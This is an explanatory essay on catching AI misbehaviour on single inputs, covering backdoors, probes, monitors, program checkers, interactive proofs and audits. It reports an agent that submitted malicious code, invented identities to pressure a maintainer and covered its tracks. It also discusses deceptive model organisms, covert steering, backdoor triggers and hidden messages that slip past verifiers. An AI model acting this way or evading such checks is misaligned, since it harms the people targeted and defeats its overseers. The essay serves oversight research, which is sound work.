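# Catching a Model's Misbehaviour on One Input Without Understanding the Whole Model

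## The question and the distinctions it needs

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the model performs well. Nobody writes down the model's behaviour in advance, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do on every input. People use such models anyway, so an overseer, either a person or a trusted program, has to decide whether to rely on each output. The overseer can accept the output, reject it, or flag it for a closer look. Work in complexity theory, cryptography and machine learning bears on how well an overseer can do this without knowing how the model works.

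A case from July 2026 shows the task in its simplest form. An AI agent proposed a code change to a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a hacking exercise with open internet access and the usual misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the change contained malicious code, and the agent invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and didn't need to know anything about Mythos 5's weights, training or goals to do so, because whether code is malicious doesn't depend on who wrote it.

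The question is whether an overseer, given one input and a model's output on it, can tell if the output is bad, with tolerably few false alarms and misses, without first working out how the whole model works. The answer depends heavily on what is bad about the output.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

A wrong answer is the plainest kind of misbehaviour. If a model says that 91 is prime, anyone who has the question and the answer can check on paper that 7 × 13 = 91. If the model forecasts that a river will crest on Thursday, the overseer has to check the river itself. Whether an answer is wrong depends sometimes on only the question and the output, and sometimes on the world, but never on what happens inside the model.

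A visibly harmful action is one whose harm an informed observer could recognise from the action itself. The code change is an example. Its harm depends on what the code would do if someone ran it, which an observer can work out from the output and ordinary knowledge of whose computers are at stake. One member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment designed for suspicious code to check it.

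A knowing falsehood is a statement that a model makes while believing it is false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) adopted this definition in *Telling FIBS* to avoid arguing about whether a model intends to deceive. Their central example is a model that denies having a hidden goal. They trained detectors and tested them on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Two of these organisms gave the same denial, but only one of them was lying. Whether a statement is a knowing falsehood depends on what the model believes, so the statement alone can't settle the question. Checking the statement against the world can't settle it either, since a model can say something true while believing it is false.

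Attributing belief to a neural network is awkward, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the fact, such as a test result that the model reads and then misreports. The model may give one answer without pressure and the opposite answer under pressure. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training. An overseer can catch the lie from the transcript alone only when the conversation contains the evidence.

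The GitHub case raises this problem too. When someone publicly challenged the code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It is much harder to say whether the agent thought it was deceiving a real person. In its reasoning it had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation for AISI. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider on the real internet. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it mostly said that the attack would harm a real person. Its answers and its actions therefore point to different beliefs. The maintainer was able to reject the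 code without knowing what the agent believed.

The remaining kind is a good-looking output produced for a bad reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to steer business customers who asked about renting AI chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. Suppose Bird Labs really had the best offer one day. The recommendation would be correct and harmless, and the model might even believe it, but the customer would want to know that the model would have recommended Bird Labs even if it had charged twice as much. Whether the recommendation was made for a bad reason depends on which computation inside the model produced it.

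The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, focuses mainly on this kind. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* lists outputs with two possible causes. For example, a diamond may appear on camera because it is in the vault or because someone tampered with the camera. A model asked if at least one of two statements is true may give the same "yes" because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true.

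### Three senses of "understanding the whole model"

"Understanding" usually means having an account that a human can follow, such as that one part of the network detects negation and another looks up the capital of France. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, mostly aim for such accounts and settle for partial ones. They often want explanations that are small, as ARC notes in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*.

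In *Competing with sampling*, ARC instead aims for an explanation in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to work out properties of the network's behaviour. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. This demand is looser than the usual one because nobody has to be able to read the explanation, but also stricter because it has to cover the whole network.

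Understanding a model can also mean being able to predict its output on new inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "prediction strategy" for an algorithm that is given a function's values on random samples and must then predict its value on a fresh one. A second network that had learned to imitate the first would qualify, even though its owner might have no idea why either network answers as it does. An overseer worried about tampering could predict what the untampered model would have output, compare that with the actual output, and flag a mismatch.

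It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others, so a method that works "without understanding the model" may still depend on one of them. The maintainer needed none of them. ARC's plan for catching outputs with bad causes requires the algorithmic account, at least for the behaviour in question, but not a human-readable one.

### Judging one input against searching the model

Run-time detection means judging a given input and output as they occur. The alternative is to search the model itself for faults, without a suspect input. Backdoors show the difference most clearly. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, while it behaves normally on almost all others. An overseer searching the model has to decide whether it contains a backdoor at all, whereas one doing run-time detection only has to decide whether the current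 input is a trigger.

Searching a model for the trigger that makes it misbehave can be hopeless. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant backdoors that no feasible examination of the model alone would reveal, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose to study run-time detection. ARC expects recognising a trigger to be "radically easier" than finding one, and there are two good reasons to agree.

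A run-time overseer has two advantages over someone searching for an input that triggers bad behaviour. First, the overseer already has the input, while the searcher must find it among all possible inputs. A model that reads 1,000 bits has 2^1000 of them, more than a 1 followed by 300 zeros. Second, the mechanism that produces the bad behaviour is active on that input and idle on most others, so the overseer watches the model while the mechanism is active.

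Christiano and colleagues show that this can work for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, they prove that a defender can recognise a trigger by counting the questions used to reach the answer and flagging the input if the count is too high. The defender never runs the tree on any other input and learns nothing about what it computes elsewhere. This result does not cover neural networks. Having the input helps a great deal but does not guarantee a defence, because the same paper also proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient run-time defence exists for general circuits.

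### What the overseer can see

An overseer with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal computation, including the activations, the numbers the network computes while processing one input. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as lying, from activations. A black-box monitor is typically another language model that reads a transcript; Hollinsworth and colleagues had theirs rate how suspicious each step of an agent's work was, from 0 to 100. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action.

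Black-box access can be enough to catch a wrong answer or a visibly harmful action, because the deciding fact is outside the model. But a detector that reads only the words of the two identical denials must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. A probe might tell them apart, because the activations behind the two denials can differ.

Black-box overseers can get around this by asking the model other questions. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure, kept the questions it answered the same way every time, and then added a hint that pushed it towards a different answer. The ten neutral answers are decent evidence of what the model believes. But they come from inputs other than the suspect one, so an overseer who uses them has started, in a small way, to study the model and not just the suspect output.

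### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a score, and the overseer picks a threshold above which to flag. Take ten invented cases, four bad and six good, with a threshold of 50:

| Case | Truth | Score | Flagged at 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | 95 | yes |
| B | bad | 80 | yes |
| C | good | 70 | yes |
| D | bad | 60 | yes |
| E | good | 40 | no |
| F | bad | 35 | no |
| G | good | 30 | no |
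| H | good | 20 | no |
| I | good | 15 | no |
| J | good | 5 | no |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. Here it catches A, B and D but misses F, so recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. Here that is only C out of six, or about 17%. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. Raising it to 75 removes the false positive, but the detector then also misses D and recall falls to 50%. Lowering it to 33 catches all four bad cases but wrongly flags two good ones, a false positive rate of 33%.

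AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The table has four bad cases and six good ones, which makes 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six good cases, D outscores five and F outscores four. The bad case therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

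Detectors with similarly high AUROCs can differ widely in how much misbehaviour they catch at a low false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors at spotting sabotage by AI agents, and the best AUROCs for the two methods were 98.7% and 97.7%. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on one of the models caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a leading text monitor did. An overseer who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore care about recall at a low false positive rate. This matters even more when bad cases are rare, because even a 1% rate can then produce more false alarms than true ones.

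### What one catch leaves undone

Refusing one code change did not show how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. To find out, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its exercise, which covered seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test conditions encouraged the behaviour, and AISI could not say how likely it would be elsewhere. After four separate incidents in other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts selected by a first scan, and found no further cases of similar severity.

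Counting failures works when they happen one time in five, but it is impractical when they are rare. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so the combined chance is one in 10^18. Estimating that by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. In 2026 ARC described its goal as estimating how often unacceptable behaviour will occur without needing even one sample of it. That requires knowledge of the model's structure, which the maintainer did not need.

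Timing is the other gap, because a flag can come after an action has taken effect. The code change could do nothing until a human approved it, so a refusal was enough. But the agent had also sent messages and files directly to real people, and those could not be stopped once sent. AISI's alert came from general network monitoring on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour. ARC hopes a flag would let the overseer shut the system down and retrain it on the offending case, but it concedes that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high. The shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or the overseer might still have no adequate way to supervise the model on that case.

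## Theorems that one answer can be checked from outside

When a question has a precise right answer, an overseer can sometimes check a single answer with a mathematical guarantee that holds no matter what produced the answer. Computer scientists worked out the basic definitions for this kind of checking in the 1980s, for ordinary programs with bugs, and most of them apply unchanged to AI models.

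### Checking a program one output at a time

Programmers used to have two ways to check whether a program worked. They could formally verify it, by proving that it is correct on every input. Such a proof is nearly always far more complex than the program, as Warmbrand (2003) notes in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, and it doesn't cover faults in the hardware that runs the program. Or they could try the program on some sample inputs, which doesn't show whether it is right on the input the user cares about.

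Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed checking each output as it arrives. Take a function f, such as multiplication. A checker for f is a randomised program that works with any program P that supposedly computes f, and with one input x. It has only black-box access to P, but it can run P on other inputs as well as x. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

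- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x).
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that this output is right, while rejection only shows that P has a fault somewhere. The same checker works for every P, so nobody has to analyse P first. The abstract of a US research grant on program checking, hosted by Grantome, contrasts checking, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for the input at hand, with formal verification, which establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs.

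A checker must also run faster than the known programs for f, not counting the time P takes. Without this rule, a checker could compute f with a second program, which might contain the same mistake as P.

In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) showed how to build checkers for many numerical functions from two parts. A self-tester estimates how often the program P errs on random inputs. If P errs rarely enough, a self-corrector can use it to compute f(x) correctly for any chosen x.

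Suppose P computes remainders on division by 7, for numbers from 0 to 223, and the overseer wants the remainder of 100. The corrector picks a random number in the range, say 150. It then finds the number that gives 100 when added to 150, wrapping round to 0 after 223. That number is 174, because 150 + 174 = 324 = 224 + 100. Wrapping doesn't change the remainder, because 224 is a multiple of 7. If P correctly gives the remainders 3 and 6, the corrector adds them to get 9 and divides by 7, which leaves 2, the remainder of 100. Each of the two numbers, taken separately, is uniformly random over the range. So if P errs on a fifth of all inputs, the chance that it gets at least one of them wrong is at most two fifths. The corrector tries many such splits and returns the most common result.

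The tester works without any known right answers. It picks random pairs of numbers and checks whether P's remainders add up as true remainders would. A program that always outputs 0 would pass that test, so the tester also checks whether P's outputs on neighbouring numbers differ by 1, as they should. The tester and the corrector together make a checker, because the tester detects frequent errors and, when errors are rare, the corrected value for 100 is almost certainly right. The overseer can then compare that value with P's own output for 100.

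This procedure avoids a fault on one input, such as a backdoor trigger, because the corrector almost never runs P on that input. But it needs a function that splits into random pieces, and nobody knows how to split "Is this code malicious?" that way. It also assumes that P's answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. A chatbot that saw both 150 and 174 in the same conversation could work out that the overseer was interested in 100 and adjust its second answer, so the overseer would have to ask each question in a fresh session.

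### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication has an even simpler check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Someone claims the product AB is the matrix C with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The last entry should be 12, but the overseer doesn't know that and wants to avoid redoing the multiplication.

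The overseer flips a coin for each entry of a short vector t, making it 0 or 1, and then computes A(Bt) and Ct. If C really equals AB, the two results agree for every t. Suppose the coins give t = (1, 1). Multiplying each row of B by t gives Bt = (2 + 0, 1 + 3) = (2, 4). Multiplying each row of A by that gives A(Bt) = (1·2 + 2·4, 3·2 + 4·4) = (10, 22). But Ct = (4 + 6, 10 + 13) = (10, 23), so the overseer rejects C. There are four possible vectors:

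| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one round misses it with probability one half. For matrices of any size, the probability of missing an error in one round is at most one half. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the short proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. Entry j of Dt is then that nonzero number times the kth coin, plus a remainder that depends only on the other coins. With the other coins fixed, changing the kth coin from 0 to 1 changes entry j, so at most one of the two settings can make it zero. The overseer therefore misses the error at most half the time.

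Each new random vector halves the bound again. A wrong product passes 10 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,024, and 20 rounds with probability below one in a million, while a correct product always passes.

For matrices this small, the test saves no work, because one round takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes only 8. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one round takes three million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

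The overseer has to draw t after receiving C. Someone who knew in advance that t would be (1, 1) could submit a wrong C, with rows (4, 6) and (11, 11), that would pass the check.

### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test needs only C from whoever computed it. For harder problems the overseer may need to ask follow-up questions, and a dishonest respondent can adapt its answers to them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985 to cover this case.

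An interactive proof has a weak but trusted verifier and a powerful but untrusted prover. In the version that Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) use in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the verifier starts with an input x and a claimed answer y. It sends questions to the prover over a fixed number of rounds, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. The verifier has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If F(x) is the correct answer, the verifier must give two guarantees:

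- Completeness: some honest prover can make the verifier accept F(x) with certainty, for every x.
- Soundness: for every prover, every x and every y other than F(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. For one round of Freivalds' test it is one half.

The soundness theorem holds for "every prover", so the prover's inner workings don't matter. This includes provers with unlimited computing power that have read the verifier's code, but not provers that can predict its coin flips. The proof of soundness uses only the verifier's rules and the function F, as in the argument about the matrix D. The theorem therefore covers an AI model with unknown weights and aims. A detector trained on examples of bad outputs has no such guarantee, because the next model may differ from the ones that produced the examples.

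Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it takes an astronomically long time. The honest prover may then need that much time as well. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built more practical protocols for computations that split into many parallel steps. In these protocols the honest prover is efficient, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

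### Models trained to prove their answers

Soundness protects the overseer from wrong answers, but it doesn't enable a model to prove right ones. Amit and colleagues therefore defined and trained Self-Proving models, which first give an answer and then act as the prover for it. For a given verifier and distribution of inputs, a model is β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answer to a random input from that distribution with probability at least β.

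This definition combines an average-case guarantee about the model with a worst-case guarantee about the verifier. The model only has to prove its answers on most inputs, because no training method can guarantee success on all of them. But the verifier rejects wrong answers on every input, up to the soundness error. If users start asking unfamiliar questions, the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but the verifier's guarantee still holds. A benchmark accuracy score offers no such protection on a particular question, because it is an average over many.

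The simpler of Amit and colleagues' two training methods, Transcript Learning, trains the model to imitate an honest prover's side of many conversations in which the prover convinced the verifier. They proved that this method works under certain conditions, one of which, a kind of convexity, doesn't generally hold for neural networks. In the other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model tries to convince the verifier by itself, and training reinforces only the attempts that the verifier accepts. This needs no examples from an honest prover, but the model must already succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce.

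Developers have since trained large language models with a closely related method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Much of that training compares the model's answer with a stored solution. An overseer has no stored solution for a new question, so a model trained this way may not be able to prove anything to its users.

Amit and colleagues tested their methods on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model's proof consists of two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1·212 − 1·159 = 53, and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 1·212 − 1·159, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that wrongly answered 1 could not find a proof, because every sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a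 multiple of 53. No wrong answer can pass the checks, so the verifier's soundness error is zero.

They trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
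| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers in the proof. Showing the model these steps during training worked much better than training it with verifier feedback, which took over a month on one graphics processor.

If an overseer accepts only proved answers, no wrong answer can pass, so recall is 100%. The false positive rate, here the share of correct answers left unproved, is about 39% after plain Transcript Learning and under 3% when training includes the intermediate steps. The plain Transcript Learning model, which scored 60.3%, answered nearly every question correctly but couldn't prove many of its answers.

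The experiment shows that models can learn to prove answers, but not that this is useful yet, because a computer can find greatest common divisors quickly without a neural network. Each new task would also need its own verifier and, with these methods, its own separately trained model.

### When the verifier is a person

The verifiers described so far are programs that make every check correctly. A person checking by hand makes mistakes, and even an honest chatbot sometimes fails to answer a fair question. Zhang and colleagues worked out how far the guarantees still hold when both can happen. Their human verifier asks the model for details and checks them, without relying on the model's account of how it reached its answer. They call this "verifiability without transparency".

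Three numbers describe each round:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly. For Freivalds' test, q is one half.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true.

The analysis assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. A false claim then passes one round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With q = 0.5 and c = 0.99, this bound is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for a perfect verifier.

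The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. To set that number, the person chooses a tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, say 5%, and multiplies together the bounds for the individual rounds until the product drops below it. In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays within this limit, whatever the model does, even if it adapts its replies to all the earlier questions. In their second, they prove that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least a·c if one round is needed, with another factor of a·c for each further round.

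Both products shrink as the review gets longer. A false claim has to survive more checks, but a true claim also has more chances to fail because of a bad reply or human error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a person checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices by Freivalds' test. They want to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true claims at least 90% of the time. Only a five-round review meets both targets, accepting false claims with probability at most 3.3% and true claims with probability at least 91.1%. With four rounds, the bound on false acceptance is still 6.5%, and with six, the guarantee for true claims drops below 90%.

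The person could instead multiply the matrices in full and compare the result with the claim. Done correctly, this check catches every error. But it is more work, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets it right with a probability of only 93.8%. A false claim could then get through 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target. Five small checks meet both targets, even though each is weaker than the full multiplication, because a false claim has to pass all five.

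This advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is for a person, and Zhang and colleagues chose that figure. When they halve the assumed mental load, the full multiplication meets both targets too. They haven't measured how reliably people do either kind of check, and their simulations don't measure it either, because they use a language model in the human's place. An average success rate from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the bound c has to hold against every model, including one that replies accurately but presents its replies in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake.

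The other input, q, is easier to justify for a matrix product because it follows from algebra. When the person checks randomly chosen parts of a claim, q depends on how much of the claim is faulty.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians recently accepted a very large AI-made result in this way. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came without a paper people could read, and that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

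A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. In terms of interactive proofs, this was a single-message protocol in which the prover sent a very long proof and the verifier read it without sending any queries.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that they checked, one of which was that the formal statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), over a year before the proof appeared. So the statement didn't come from the party that wanted its proof accepted, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed it.

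The code had to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. It also had to prove the right statement, since a theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis could be a much weaker statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Finally, the proof had to be valid. Lean's kernel, which checks each step against the rules of logic, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of them worked on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

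The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

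None of this required anyone to study Claude or understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages on 22 November, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself doesn't prove. Without a formal proof, readers have to look for mistakes themselves. Around the day of the certification, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online, and Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

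Readers still have to trust that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. If Mathlib subtly misdefined the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, every checker would correctly certify a theorem about the wrong function. No checker can detect this, because it has no access to what mathematicians mean. Readers also have to trust the checking software, the hardware it runs on, and the logical axioms it assumes. Using several independent checkers helps a lot here, since a false step would have to get past all of them.

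The statement and the checkers are much easier to trust than 17 million lines. The statement is short enough for experts to examine word by word, and the checkers stay the same from one proof to the next, so people can keep testing them.

### The need for a specification

All of these methods need a specification, an exact definition of a right answer. The specification for a greatest common divisor takes one line. Specialists had to build up a formal theory before they could write one for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has written one for "this code change is safe to merge" or "this is good medical advice". Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work and contested judgments from their guarantees for this reason. Tasks that people can judge but not define need a different kind of proof system.

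A specification can also omit something the overseer cares about, as the Lean community's precaution with the exported proof illustrates. A file could contain both a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis and code that attacks the computer compiling it. The file would still meet the specification "proves the Riemann hypothesis".

The greatest common divisor has a less obvious form of this problem. The numbers 1 and −1 prove that 53 is the answer for 212 and 159, but so do 4 and −5, because 4·212 − 5·159 = 53. A model could choose between valid proofs for an unrelated reason, such as passing a message to another program, and the verifier would accept either. Soundness rules out wrong answers, but it doesn't show why the model chose this output over other acceptable ones, or whether the model believed it.

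Cryptographers have also developed proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced an output but not that the output is correct. The company running the model first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, the company supplies a proof that running those weights on the customer's input produced that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

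This is useful to a customer who suspects the company of substituting a cheaper model. But the proof establishes only that the output came from the committed model. If that model has a backdoor and the input contains the trigger, the harmful output will still come with a valid proof.

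## Spot checks and what sampling can tell

An overseer who can't check everything can check a random sample. Sampling the parts of one answer gives evidence about that answer, while sampling a model's answers gives evidence about how often the model fails. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is almost the same for both.

### Checking random parts of one answer

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. For the claim to be true, each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are free, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. The organiser lists every such requirement, draws one at random, asks the chatbot for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15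 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions don't overlap, the check fails whatever the chatbot says.

If the schedule breaks exactly one of J requirements, a random check finds it with probability 1/J, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/J)^k. With 200 requirements, 100 checks miss it 61% of the time and 200 checks miss it 37% of the time. The organiser needs 598 checks to bring the chance of a miss below 5%, nearly three times as many as checking every requirement once. Independent checks often repeat a requirement. Ruling out repeats helps, but the organiser must still check 190 of the 200 requirements for a 95% chance of finding the broken one.

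Spot checks save work when errors are widespread:

| Broken requirements out of 200 | Independent checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 598 |
| 10 | 59 |
| 20 | 29 |
| 100 | 5 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of requirements the schedule breaks, not on the length of the list, so 29 checks are also enough for a list of 200,000 requirements if the schedule breaks a tenth of them.

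The organiser doesn't need to know anything about the chatbot, but the list must be complete, because the organiser can never draw a conflict that isn't on it. The records must also stay fixed, and the draws must be random. An organiser who only follows up entries that look suspicious loses the guarantee, since the chatbot's answers can influence what looks suspicious. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing in advance the probability that each round uses a random draw. If that probability is one half, each round still has at least a 1/(2J) chance of finding a lone conflict.

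If a code change of 10,000 lines contains one malicious line, a reviewer who reads 100 random lines has a 1% chance of seeing it.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Formal proofs can be rewritten to avoid this problem. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, proved in the 1990s, covers any claim with a proof that a computer can check in reasonable time. The prover can rewrite such a proof in a longer form that the verifier checks by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof of a true claim always passes, and anything the prover submits for a false claim fails with probability at least one half. Repeating the check seven times independently reduces the chance of missing a false claim to at most 1 in 128.

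The rewriting relies on codes that spread a small difference over the whole text. For example, the three bits 1, 0, 1 can be encoded as eight bits, one for each subset of the three positions. Each encoded bit is 1 if its subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Changing one of the original bits changes the four encoded bits whose subsets include it. Any two different three-bit messages have encodings that differ in exactly four places, so reading one random place distinguishes them half the time.

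A dishonest prover might submit a string that doesn't encode anything, so the verifier also tests whether the entries are consistent with each other, much as the self-tester in the previous section tested whether a program's remainders added up. It makes further random checks to test whether the encoded text is a valid proof of the claim. The subset code doubles in length with every extra bit of text, so the full construction uses shorter codes, whose length is at most a fixed power of the original text's length.

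The prover has to do most of the work. It must start with a complete formal proof, compute the encoding, and fix the encoded text before the verifier chooses where to look, for example by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. In principle a prover could encode Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, but computers can already read the whole proof.

Ordinary reports and code don't have this form. Each line of a program usually appears once, so a malicious line can leave all the others unchanged. Asking a model for a longer report with more cross-references wouldn't give the overseer the theorem's guarantee, because a false statement still wouldn't have to cause inconsistencies in a large share of the text. Even with the theorem, the overseer needs a formal specification.

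### Auditing a share of many answers

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen answers from a model and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of its answers, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the auditor needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p answers when p is small. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 answers with no failures, below one in a thousand takes about 3,000, and below one in a million takes about three million.

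This assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognises only 75% of failures needs about 400 clean answers for the 1% bound.

An audit requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it is a poor defence against a rare catastrophe. If a model gives a billion answers a year and one of them would be catastrophic, an auditor who checks a random 1% of them, or ten million answers, has a 1% chance of including the catastrophic one. The audit will almost certainly find no failures, and the auditor can then truthfully report a failure rate below 3 in 10 million, which would still allow up to 300 catastrophes a year.

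When the failure probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of inputs sampled, the fraction of failures in the sample is almost always zero. Sampling therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, as Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The audit also covers only inputs like those sampled. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it infers from the documents it reads that the year is 2032. Every audit before then could find no failures. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit.

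### Certifying an average with the owner's help

Audits are expensive when people have to judge each output. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can pass most of this work to the model's owner without having to trust the owner. In their simplest protocol, the auditor spot-checks the owner's work.

Suppose the owner claims that 2% of the model's outputs are harmful, but the true figure is 5%. The auditor draws 10,000 random inputs and asks the owner for a verdict on each output. About 500 of the outputs are harmful, so to support the 2% claim the owner has to label about 300 of them harmless, which makes 3% of the verdicts false. If the auditor then re-evaluates 100 outputs at random, the chance of finding no false verdict is 0.97^100, or just under 5%.

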